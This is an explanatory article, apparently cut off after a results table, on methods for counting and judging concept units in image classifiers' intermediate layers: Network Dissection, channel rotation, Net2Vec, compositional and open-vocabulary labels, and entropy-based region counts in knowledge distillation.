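# Counting concept units in the intermediate layers of neural networks, and how reliable the counts are

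## What is being counted, and why anyone counts it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its intermediate layers, between the pixels and the probabilities, hold large arrays of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Since about 2017, several research groups have tried to count the meaningful things in such a layer: detectors for object parts, image regions that point to one class, joint effects of several regions, and directions in the space of activations. Each of these is a concept unit, meaning a piece of a layer's content that somebody has counted as one meaningful thing. Many of these researchers also sort the units into reliable and noisy ones, and some treat a high count or a high share of reliable units as a sign of a better network.

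Birds come up often in this literature. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which produced several of the counts, ran many of its experiments on photographs of 200 bird species. The classifier has to tell apart birds that differ in details such as a wing bar or the colour of the crown.

### One photograph, layer by layer

VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, can take as input a photograph of a woodpecker on a branch, 224 pixels on each side. More accurate classifiers exist today, but many of the counting experiments used VGG-16, and its structure is regular enough to follow. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as 13 convolutional layers, named conv1_1 through conv5_3, followed by three fully connected layers.

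The photograph enters as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer slides 64 filters over it, each three by three pixels. At every position, each filter produces one number, its activation, which is high where the patch fits the filter's pattern. One filter's map of activations over all positions is a channel. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) calls it a unit. The next layer slides its own filters over those 64 channels, and later layers repeat the process. The network halves the width and height of its maps four times before conv5_3, which has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions each. The fully connected layers combine all of these numbers into one score per species, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities.

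The block of numbers in conv5_3 (512 × 14 × 14, about 100,000 of them) can be divided by channel into 512 maps, each showing where one pattern occurs in the image, or by position into 196 vectors of 512 numbers. Li, Wang and Zhang (*Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs*, 2021) call such a vector a regional feature and take it to describe mainly one region of the image.

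The receptive field of a position is the patch of pixels that can affect its activations, and it grows with every layer. At conv5_3 it is 196 pixels wide, most of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. Li and colleagues can still speak of regions because the pixels that strongly affect the activations, called the actual receptive field, cover a much smaller patch than the theoretical receptive field. The vector over the woodpecker's head should therefore mostly represent the head.

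That assumption holds up poorly in newer networks. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested vision transformers, in which every position can draw on every other. They took only the features lying over one part of a bird, such as the head, and trained a simple linear classifier on them to predict attributes of another part, such as the wing. With DINOv3, a large pretrained model, features from the wrong part predicted the attributes almost as well as features from the right one. Some of this is because heads and wings are correlated in real birds. To check how much was leakage between positions, they also cut out the part before the network processed it, so that no information could leak in from the rest of the bird, and the leakage fell substantially. In such a model, a unit that looks like a "head" unit by position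 may represent the whole bird.

Nearly every count also uses the terms foreground and background. Annotators outline the bird; the pixels inside the outline are the foreground, and the branch, leaves and sky are the background. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) treats what a network takes from the foreground as relevant to the task and what it takes from the background as irrelevant. This is convenient but only roughly true, because the background can help identify the bird. Bark, for example, is some evidence for a woodpecker.

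The other term is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, which are the starting weights and usually the order of the photographs. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data with different seeds, often have nearly the same accuracy. But Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond* that networks with different starting conditions usually converge to different representations. A count from one network is therefore a sample of one, and a difference of a few units between two networks may be due to chance.

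### Why accuracy was not enough

Researchers usually judge a classifier by holding back some photographs during training and measuring what share of them it labels correctly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how this can go wrong. Information that will be missing in real use can leak into the data; in one medical dataset, the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the diagnosis. The cases a model is later used on can also differ from those it was trained on.

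"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. Its predictions were driven by words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and carried the same headers, so the test could not expose the problem.

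A bird classifier can fail in the same way. If most woodpeckers in the collection sit on bark and most gulls fly over the sea, the network can score well by recognizing bark and sea. Such cues are called shortcuts because they predict the label in the data at hand but are not what the task is about. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes how shortcuts support high accuracy on familiar data and fail once the link between cue and label changes. Training reinforces any cue that lowers the error, including shortcuts. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), networks rely on a simple spurious cue even when a more informative one is available, if the informative cue is harder to learn.

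There is a good deal of evidence for this in natural images. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) reports that wildlife-camera classifiers lose much of their accuracy at locations absent from training, and that classifiers still label a non-trivial share of ImageNet images correctly when the object has been removed. In six of eight agricultural datasets, classifiers beat chance on patches that showed mostly background. Aniraj and colleagues cite work that found background bias in large vision-language models too.

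Researchers wanted a second measure, taken inside the network. Liang and colleagues argue that test accuracy cannot establish whether a network's representations are correct, citing leaked and shifted data. In their bird experiment, AlexNet, an older and shallower network, reached 57.0% accuracy and ResNet-34 reached 73.1%. These scores don't show what AlexNet failed to learn, but by comparing the two networks' intermediate features, Liang and colleagues found that AlexNet had mainly encoded the look of the head and had missed patterns on the torso.

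Pictures can also show what a layer responds to, but a person has to interpret each one. Counts can be compared across layers, training stages and networks if the method is sound. They might also reveal differences that accuracy cannot. Bau and colleagues showed in 2017 that two representations can separate the classes equally well but differ greatly in how many human concepts their channels match. They concluded that interpretability is a distinct quality that must be measured separately.

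To test a new measure, researchers need cases where people already have a view on which network is better, and several groups took theirs from knowledge distillation. A teacher network, usually a large one, is trained first and then left fixed. A student network then trains on the same kind of photographs to reproduce the teacher's final class probabilities or its activations in an intermediate layer. A baseline network with the student's design trains from the labels alone. The student sometimes ends up more accurate than the baseline, and since the two have the same design, a difference in their counts cannot come from size. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*, limit their explanation mainly to students that copy an intermediate layer. They argue that copying only the output passes on little of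 how the teacher encodes a picture and mostly shifts the training towards easy examples. They predict that the student will hold more units than the baseline, with more of them on the bird and fewer on the branch.

### Four things that can each be "one unit"

Researchers have not agreed on how large a unit of meaning should be. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as a smaller part of a network "that can have an independent meaning", which can be a neuron, a channel, a weighted combination of neurons or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Formally, a unit can be any function that gives one number for each input. Zhang's group also counts regions of the image. The count therefore depends heavily on which kind of unit is chosen.

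A unit can be a single channel, such as a channel of conv5_3 whose values are high wherever a bird's head appears. It stays the same unit for every photograph. In a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that the 512 channels of conv5_3 matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The total of 93 distinct concepts is lower than the number of matching channels because several channels can match the same concept, as happened with "head".

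The unit can also be a patch of a single photograph, such as the area showing a woodpecker's head. Cheng and colleagues count a patch if the layer keeps clearly more of its information than of the average background's, while Li and colleagues count it if its regional feature indicates some class strongly enough. Both methods produce a separate total for each photograph, and the figure reported for a network is the average of these totals.

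If the red crown and the barred back together raise the woodpecker score by more than the sum of their separate effects, the surplus is an interaction, and one can count the pair as its own unit. Interactions are defined with respect to an output, so one has to compute a class score from conv5_3 before attributing interactions to that layer.

Finally, "woodpecker head" may correspond to a fixed mixture of twenty channels rather than to a single one. Such a mixture is a direction in the 512-dimensional space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds candidate directions by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

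| One unit is | The total describes | Upper limit for conv5_3 with a 224-pixel photograph |
|---|---|---|
| a channel | the layer, over a whole dataset | 512 |
| an image region | one photograph | 196 positions, or 256 cells if one lays a 16 × 16 grid over the picture |
| a combination of regions | one photograph and one output score | 1,024 subsets for only ten marked regions |
| a learned direction | the layer, over a whole dataset | the size of the dictionary, which the researcher picks |

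One group can report 93 units for this layer and another 30 without either having miscounted, because the two counts have different denominators and different ceilings. Counts are comparable only within one method with the settings held fixed, and even then the random seed adds some noise.

### How many, how good, and evidence of what

The literature tends to conflate three questions. The first is how many units a layer holds, which depends on the definition of a unit and the counting procedure. The second is how many of those units are reliable, which requires a test of quality. The third is what the resulting number shows about the network, which careful counting alone can't answer.

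Measured quality depends on the test at least as much as the number found depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a network responds strongly to the bark under a woodpecker. Zhang and colleagues measure quality by the share of units that lie on the foreground, so the bark lowers the network's score. Li and colleagues call a unit reliable if it pushes the classification towards the correct class, and bark under a woodpecker may well do that. Liang and colleagues count whatever two separately trained networks have in common as reliable, and two networks trained on the same photographs may both have learned to respond to the bark. The same response can therefore be noisy by the foreground test and reliable by the other two.

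Most of the problems arise in the step from quality to evidence. Zhang and colleagues write that a high share of task-relevant units indicates a reliable representation, and they support this with a positive correlation between that share and accuracy on the bird photographs. But the units were counted because accuracy can mislead, and a count validated only by its agreement with accuracy may mislead in the same cases. A stronger test would be whether the count can distinguish two networks with equal test accuracy, one of which relies on tree bark, before either is shown a woodpecker on a metal feeder.

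A unit can also be present and meaningful but of little use. Switching a channel off and measuring how much accuracy the network loses is one way to check. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier finding that removing channels selective for a single class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other channels did. In 2020, Bau and colleagues measured accuracy class by class and found that removing 20 well-chosen channels out of 512 could reduce accuracy on one scene class almost to chance while barely changing overall accuracy. Whether a unit matters therefore depends on whether one measures overall accuracy or accuracy on a single class, and a count of units includes neither measurement.

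## Channels that match human-labelled concepts

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, counts channels. It treats each channel as producing a rough outline of something in a picture and checks whether that outline matches one that people have drawn and named. On this definition, a channel is interpretable to the degree that it matches a human concept. Many later labelling methods extend the procedure or are designed to overcome its limits.

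### From activations to a count

The method needs pictures in which the concepts are already marked. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden, which has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. These include 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours, which add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to two categories. Most labels follow outlines drawn to the pixel, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A program assigned the colour labels. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The average part has 854 example images, compared with only 38 for the average scene.

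The network under study then processes every Broden image. Bau and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each channel, so that only the top 0.5% of its activations over all positions of all images exceed it. In conv5_3 of VGG-16, which has 196 positions per image, about one position per image exceeds the cut-off on average, though for a channel that responds to a rare object, these positions will be concentrated in a few images. Bau and colleagues then enlarge the channel's map to the size of the annotated picture and keep the pixels above the cut-off, which gives a black-and-white mask for each channel and image.

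To compare the masks with a concept, they compute the intersection over union, or IoU. They count the pixels across the dataset that lie in both the channel's mask and the concept's outline, then divide this total by the total number that lie in at least one of them. Here is an invented example with one channel and three photographs: a dog close up, a dog further away, and a chair.

| Photograph | Pixels in the channel's mask | Pixels of "head" | Overlap with "head" | Pixels of "dog" | Overlap with "dog" |
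|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, close up | 300 | 1,000 | 200 | 6,000 | 280 |
| Dog, further away | 100 | 800 | 0 | 5,000 | 90 |
| Chair | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 1,800 | 200 | 11,000 | 370 |

For "head", the union is 600 + 1,800 − 200 = 2,200 pixels, so the IoU is 200 / 2,200, or about 0.09. For "dog", it is 370 / 11,230, or about 0.03. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This channel therefore counts as a detector for "head" but not for "dog", although 62% of the pixels in its mask fall on dogs and only 33% on heads. The IoU is lower for "dog" because dogs cover more pixels than heads, so the mask leaves out more of them, and each pixel left out enlarges the union.

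If a channel passes the IoU threshold for several concepts, it is assigned only the one with the highest IoU. A layer's count of unique detectors is the number of different concepts assigned to its channels. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the counts but keeps the ranking of the networks stable.

### Counts by layer, design and training task

Bau and colleagues had online raters check the labels for channels in an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. The raters saw 15 images per channel, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and judged whether a word or phrase described most of the patches. Some of the words and phrases came from Network Dissection and some from people. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, breaks the results down by kind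 of concept.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Channels with a human description that raters confirmed | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| of these, colours and textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| of these, objects and parts | 2 | 22 | 122 | 144 | 130 |
| Human descriptions rated apt in a second round | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
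| Network Dissection's labels rated apt | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Early layers mostly have channels for colours and textures, and later layers have more for objects and parts. The automatic labels match the human ones best in conv5 and poorly in conv1, where Broden's colour and texture words fit only a minority of the patterns that people could describe. The percentages also make the method look slightly better than it is, because they leave out channels without a confirmed description, 62 of the 256 in conv5. In some disagreements, the two labels are related. For one channel, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the best match in Broden was "crosswalk".

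Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several network designs and found the largest number of unique detectors in ResNet-152, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks tended to have more. However, VGG-16 comes first if the count is divided by the number of channels in the layer. Zhou and colleagues prefer the undivided count because it better reflects the variety of concepts. That is a reasonable choice, but someone who cares about the share of meaningful channels would pick VGG-16.

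The training task also affects how many detectors a network has and what they detect. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's single-object pictures, perhaps because recognising a kitchen requires recognising the objects in it. Zhou and colleagues also examined twelve self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels from tasks built from the data itself, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network, whose input was always grey, had almost no colour detectors.

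Three more AlexNets trained with new random starting weights had similar counts and nearly the same accuracy, 50.0%. Adding batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training, raised accuracy to 50.5% but lowered the count considerably. Widening conv5 from 256 to 768 channels and removing the fully connected layers produced many more unique detectors but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts.

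### Rotating the channels

Bau and colleagues note that earlier work had found random mixtures of channels to be just as interpretable as single channels. If that were generally true, any other set of directions through the same space would give about the same total, so the count would not measure anything specific to channels.

They tested this by rotating the space. Suppose channel *a* is high on heads and channel *b* is high on bark. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. The new pair holds the same information, since *a* and *b* can be recovered from it exactly. But the first new channel is high on both heads and bark, so it matches neither label well.

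Bau and colleagues did the same with all 256 channels of conv5 in the scene-trained AlexNet. They drew a 256 × 256 rotation matrix *Q* uniformly at random from all possible rotations and replaced the activation vector *r* at every position with *Qr*. Each new channel was a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. Multiplying by the transpose of *Q* restores *r*, so a network that begins its next layer with this multiplication gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The rotated layer nevertheless had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations removed fewer detectors, and the loss grew with the size of the rotation.

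Zhou and colleagues also repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on 365 kinds of scene and on another trained on ImageNet. The count fell in both, and it fell further in the scene network, where it had started higher. To test whether a network could learn from rotated activations without being given the inverse rotation, they froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. The retrained network reached 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on the rotated ones.

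This result supports using channels as a unit of counting. Something in training makes single channels match human concepts far more often than random directions do, and the 2017 count reflects this. Zhou and colleagues also noticed that, for heads, the image patches that most strongly activated a random mixture of channels looked quite consistent, although the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best channel's. This may be why earlier studies, which relied on looking at the top patches, missed the difference.

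In the same experiment, two layers held identical information and fed networks with identical outputs, but one had five times as many unique detectors as the other. The count therefore measures how well concepts line up with channels, not how many concepts the layer holds. A low count might come from a network that has learned little, or from one that has learned a lot but represents it in combinations of channels. Bau and colleagues suspect that such mixing explains the batch normalization result, because batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the activations. The experiment also compares channels only with random directions, which are a weak baseline. Directions chosen to match a concept might still do better than any channel.

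### What a match leaves open

Bau and colleagues note that a channel scores badly if it responds to an understandable concept that is absent from Broden. For example, a bird classifier could have a channel that cleanly detects barred wings, but without a label for them, the channel would fail the threshold or be counted under the label of a similar texture. The count therefore includes only matches with Broden's labels, which come largely from everyday scenes and objects.

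Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes a broader criticism. He finds the 0.04 threshold surprisingly low and notes that nobody justified it. The best matches that Bau and colleagues show reach an IoU of only about 0.3. He reports that even in ResNet, the network with the highest count, only a small fraction of the channels pass the threshold, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any channel. Other concepts match too many channels, with up to 37 in ResNet labelled "airplane", which fits badly with the idea that a network stores a concept in one place.

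Part of this criticism rests on reading the IoU as a percentage of agreement, which it isn't. A channel's mask covers 0.5% of all positions, whatever the channel responds to. If a concept covers 25 times as many pixels as the mask, the IoU is 0.04 even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. But if the mask and concept are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that only 8% of the channel's pixels lie on the concept. A channel that barely passes the threshold can therefore match a small part of a large concept precisely, or hardly match the concept at all. Both cases add equally to the count, so Freiesleben is right that the threshold needed a defence.

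His other objection is more fundamental. He argues that part of a network represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept is present and removing or changing the part changes how the network handles the concept. Network Dissection checks only the first condition, so its count of unique detectors is based on correlation. Testing the second requires an intervention, such as switching channels off.

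### Concepts spread over several channels

The rotation experiment left open whether a well-chosen mixture of channels could match a concept better than the best single channel. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested this in *Net2Vec*. They reasoned that a network may need far more concepts than a layer has channels, so at least some concepts have to share channels. Working in the opposite direction from Bau and colleagues, they started with each of 682 outlined Broden concepts and found the single AlexNet channel that traced it best. They then trained weights that combined all the layer's channels to trace the same concept, and compared this combination with the single channel on images held back from training.

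The weighted combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts in conv5 and 91.6% in conv1. On the yes-or-no task of telling whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image, the conv5 figure was 88.1%. For some colours, the combination scored four times as high as the best channel. Many of the exceptions were concepts with few examples, where the weights had overfitted. On the yes-or-no task in conv5, 103 of the 133 exceptions had at most 20 training images.

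The combinations outlined concepts best when they used about 8 of the layer's 256 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Concepts often shared a channel. For example, one conv5 channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In most layers, a substantial portion of the channels were never the best choice for any concept. Fong and Vedaldi also looked at single images and found that the best dog channel had an IoU of zero on many pictures of dogs, often because none of its activations cleared the cut-off. Adding up pixels over the whole dataset hides such misses.

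Using combinations of channels instead of single channels improved the scores of ordinary supervised networks by a factor of two to four, and those of self-supervised networks by a factor of five to six. The 2017 counts had found few object detectors in the self-supervised networks, but these networks evidently contained more information about Broden's concepts than the counts suggested, spread across more channels than in the supervised networks.

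A second group of successors still labelled single channels but used more elaborate labels. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a channel with a formula that joins Broden concepts by AND, OR and NOT, for example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Because there are too many formulas to try them all, the search starts from single concepts, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extends each by one more concept, and repeats these last two steps until the formulas reach a set length.

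In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for one-concept formulas to 0.099 for ten-concept formulas. Some increase was inevitable, because a longer formula can always fall back on a shorter one. Network Dissection labels channel 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, and so counts it as a bullring detector. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, includes pitches, baseball fields and courts for tennis, volleyball and badminton, and excludes football fields, so the channel detects sports grounds in general. Another formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", combines seemingly unrelated concepts, but the pictures all contain vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.

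The mean of 0.059 is above the threshold, which suggests that it was fairly common for channels in this smaller network to pass, at least with the scene-oriented vocabulary that Mu and Andreas used. This also qualifies Freiesleben's point about how few channels pass.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% had a coherent meaning, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. The network was more often right on inputs where an easily described channel was active (IoU and accuracy had a correlation of 0.31). In a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The neurons that short formulas described best had picked up crude shortcuts, such as treating a verb like "sleeping" in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction.

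Two later papers address weaknesses in the formula method. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, observe that formula labels explain only a channel's highest activations, and extend the search to several ranges of activation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces the step-by-step search, which can miss the formula with the highest IoU, with one that always finds it.

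### Labels without a fixed list

All of these methods need pictures with outlined concepts. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for channel labels, notes that two of them, Network Dissection and the formula method, suit mainly convolutional networks. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for outlines by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions, which can score how well any text fits any picture. The method scores a large set of unlabelled pictures against the 20,000 most common English words, records the channel's mean activation on each picture, and picks the word whose scores best follow the channel's activations. The version that worked best uses only the 100 pictures with the highest activations and marks down words that also fit the top pictures of other channels.

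Each output neuron stands for a known class, so labels for the output layer can be checked. On 267 scene classes that also occur in Broden, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of the neurons, against 44% for Network Dissection. Channels in intermediate layers have no official names to compare with, but CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons there. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took over four hours.

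These labels are guesses from resemblance. In one experiment, Oikarinen and Weng used a picture collection with no birds in it and still found the right species for 22 of 59 output neurons, in two cases identifying herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The method can therefore name a concept that appears in none of the pictures shown to the channel. It also averages each channel's map into one number, so it ignores where in the picture the channel was active.

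In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) try to correct a common error in such labels. If the pictures that most strongly activate a channel show cats in cartons, a labelling model will probably answer "cat", even if the channel responds to the carton. They therefore pair each strongly activating picture with the most similar picture on which the channel's activation is below average, such as a cat without a carton. A vision-language model receives both sets and describes what only the first contains. To choose the final label, they represent each strongly activating picture as a vector and subtract some of what it shares with its lookalike. The amount subtracted is adjustable, because subtracting everything shared could remove part of the real concept. They report more specific and more faithful labels than those from earlier methods, including for a skin-lesion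 classifier.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose labels for a channel and then tests them. An image generator draws five pictures of each proposed concept, and the channel's mean activation on them is the label's score. Over ten rounds, the language model uses the earlier scores to propose new labels. In one case the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the final labels were absent from the starting list of 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gives an idea of how much a fixed vocabulary misses, even one close to the network's training data.

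On CoSy, which compares a channel's activations on generated pictures of its label with those on other pictures, LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this comparison. LINE and the benchmark use the same image generator, and the benchmark's measures fail some of the sanity checks that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng proposed in 2025. With another generator, LINE scored lower but stayed ahead. They also tested the labels on real photographs, correlating each channel's activation with a CLIP-like model's rating of how well the label fits the photograph. LINE again came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05. This is partly because most photographs contain nothing relevant to a given channel. Still, the best current labels seem to explain a channel's strongest responses but very little of its other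 activity.

The share of channels that can be given a good label varies widely between studies. Mu and Andreas found 69% and Oikarinen and Weng found 65.5%, but Bouanani and colleagues report that only about 20% of neurons were explainable under the criteria of an earlier method, FALCON. The studies used different networks and different tests, which ranged from a lenient human judgement to a strict automatic one.

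Open vocabularies also make counting harder. CLIP-Dissect and LINE always return their best label, so anyone counting reliable units has to add a threshold. When a label can be any phrase, the number of distinct concepts also depends on how finely the person counting distinguishes meanings. For one channel, LINE gave "hen" where older methods gave "chicken". If LINE labelled a second channel "chicken", someone counting unique detectors would have to decide whether the layer holds one concept or two. Broden avoids this decision by using a fixed list of concepts with synonyms already merged.

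## Image regions whose information the network keeps

A count that starts from a list of named concepts misses any concept without a name, even if a language model supplies the list. Cheng and colleagues count patches of a photograph instead. A patch counts if the layer keeps clearly more information about it than about the average background. They argue that no standard list of visual concepts exists and that labelling every possible concept would cost too much. The same four researchers published an extended version in 2022 (Zhang and colleagues), which calls such a patch a knowledge point. Other papers from the group use that term for other kinds of unit.

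### Measuring what a layer keeps

One can test whether a layer keeps information about some pixels by changing them and seeing how the layer's activations change. The feature here is all of the layer's activations for the woodpecker photograph, taken as one long vector. If adding random noise to the sky behind the bird hardly changes the feature, the layer has discarded most of what distinguishes one patch of sky from another. If a little noise on the bird's head changes the feature a lot, the layer has kept a lot of information about the head.

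The way of turning this into a number comes from *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (2019). Cheng and colleagues lay a 16 × 16 grid over the photograph and add Gaussian noise to every pixel, with one noise level σᵢ (a standard deviation) for all the pixels in cell *i*. They then look for the 256 noise levels that are as high as possible while the feature stays close to its original value. Zhang and colleagues write this as a loss to minimise:

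loss = (average squared change in the feature) / δ² − α × (sum of all *H*ᵢ), where *H*ᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe)

The first term grows when the noise disturbs the feature. δ² is the average squared change that a small, fixed amount of noise causes, and dividing by it makes layers with large and small activations comparable. *H*ᵢ is the entropy of the noise in cell *i*, and α sets how much the entropy counts. If the entropy is high, many different versions of the cell lead to almost the same feature, so the feature contains little information about which version was there. Gradient descent adjusts the noise levels while the network's weights stay fixed.

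When the noise is small, the feature changes roughly in proportion to it. Let *g*ᵢ be the distance the feature moves per unit of noise in cell *i*. The average squared change is then the sum of *g*ᵢ²σᵢ² over all cells, and the loss is lowest when σᵢ equals a constant divided by *g*ᵢ, with the same constant for every cell. The entropy of a cell is therefore minus the logarithm of the feature's sensitivity to that cell, up to a constant, so "information" in this method roughly means that sensitivity.

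The feature may keep information that the classifier does not use. Zhang and colleagues point out that the layers above can amplify a change in the feature only by a limited factor, so noise that barely changes the feature also barely changes the output. The converse does not follow, because noise on the branch could change the feature a lot without affecting the species scores, if the later layers do not respond to that change. Both versions of the paper nevertheless describe low-entropy regions as the ones the network uses for its prediction.

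An advantage of this method over Network Dissection is that it uses only distances between features, so it doesn't matter which channel holds what. The rotation that removed 80% of the unique detectors in Bau and colleagues' experiment preserves these distances, so it would not change the count. Zhang and colleagues tested a different change, multiplying the weights of one layer of a VGG-16 trained on birds by four and dividing those of the next layer by four, so that the output stayed the same. The magnitudes of two gradient-based explanations changed, but the entropies did not.

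They conclude that the entropies allow fair comparisons between layers and between networks. The test doesn't fully support this, because it rescaled all the channels of a layer together. Multiplying a single channel by ten and dividing the next layer's weights for it by ten would also preserve the output, but distances between features would then mostly reflect that channel, and the entropies would generally change.

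### From entropies to a count

A cell counts as a unit if its entropy is more than *b* below the average entropy of the background cells. Cheng and colleagues set *b* to 0.2 for most networks and to 0.25 for AlexNet, because AlexNet has far fewer layers.

The constant ½ log(2πe) appears in both entropies, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves the difference between log σᵢ and the mean of log σ over the background, which is the logarithm of the background's geometric mean. A cell is therefore a unit if σᵢ is below e^(−*b*) times that geometric mean. This factor is about 0.82 for *b* = 0.2 and about 0.78 for *b* = 0.25, so at *b* = 0.2 a cell qualifies once it can take about 18% less noise than a typical background cell. Both versions of the paper call such entropies "significantly" lower, but neither bases this on a significance test.

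This example uses an invented photograph with eight cells, four on the bird and four behind it. The noise levels are in brightness steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and the differences are calculated from unrounded values.

| Cell | Noise level σᵢ | Entropy *H*ᵢ | Background average minus *H*ᵢ | Unit at *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 2.81 | 0.92 | yes |
| Wing | 7 | 3.36 | 0.36 | yes |
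| Belly | 8.5 | 3.56 | 0.16 | no |
| Tail | 11 | 3.82 | −0.09 | no |
| Branch | 6 | 3.21 | 0.51 | yes |
| Leaves | 10 | 3.72 | 0.00 | no |
| Upper sky | 12 | 3.90 | −0.18 | no |
| Lower sky | 14 | 4.06 | −0.33 | no |

The geometric mean of the four background levels is 10.0, so the cut-off is 8.2. The foreground count is 2 (head and wing) and the background count is 1 (the branch). With *b* = 0.15 the cut-off would be 8.6 and the belly would count as well.

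The quality measure, λ, is the foreground count divided by the sum of both counts, here 2/3. For a whole network, Cheng and colleagues compute λ for each photograph and average the results. Although the units need no names, people still have to outline the object. The method uses the outline first to calculate the background average and then to sort the units.

### Learning speed and detours

Two further measures describe how the network acquires its units during training. For each photograph, Cheng and colleagues find the epoch (one pass through the training pictures) after which the layer has the most foreground units. They add up how far the network's weights have moved by then, relative to the size of the starting weights. A low mean of this total over all photographs indicates that the network acquires its units quickly, and a low variance indicates that it acquires the units of different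 photographs at about the same time.

Cheng and colleagues measure detours with ρ, the number of cells that are foreground units at the end of training divided by the number that were foreground units after at least one epoch. ρ is 1 if the network never drops a unit. They illustrate detours with a network that first picks up the tree branch and later drops it, but dropping the branch doesn't affect ρ, which covers only foreground cells. A cell whose entropy hovers around the cut-off lowers ρ because it goes in and out of the count from epoch to epoch.

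### Students and baselines

The main experiments use AlexNet, three VGG networks and three ResNets. Cheng and colleagues trained them on the 200 bird species, on photographs of land mammals and on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday objects. In each comparison, the teacher, student and baseline had the same design. The researchers first trained the student's layers up to a chosen fully connected layer only to reproduce the teacher's activations at that layer. They then froze those layers and trained the remaining ones on the labels, so the counted layer learned only from the teacher. ResNets normally have a single fully connected layer, so the researchers replaced it with two convolutional and three fully connected layers.

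These are the results for the first fully connected layer on the bird photographs:

| Design | Foreground units, student | Foreground units, baseline | λ, student | λ, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 36.60 | 24.13 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| VGG-11 | 30.69 | 24.26 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16 | 43.77 | 22.50 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| VGG-19 | 40.74 | 22.42 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
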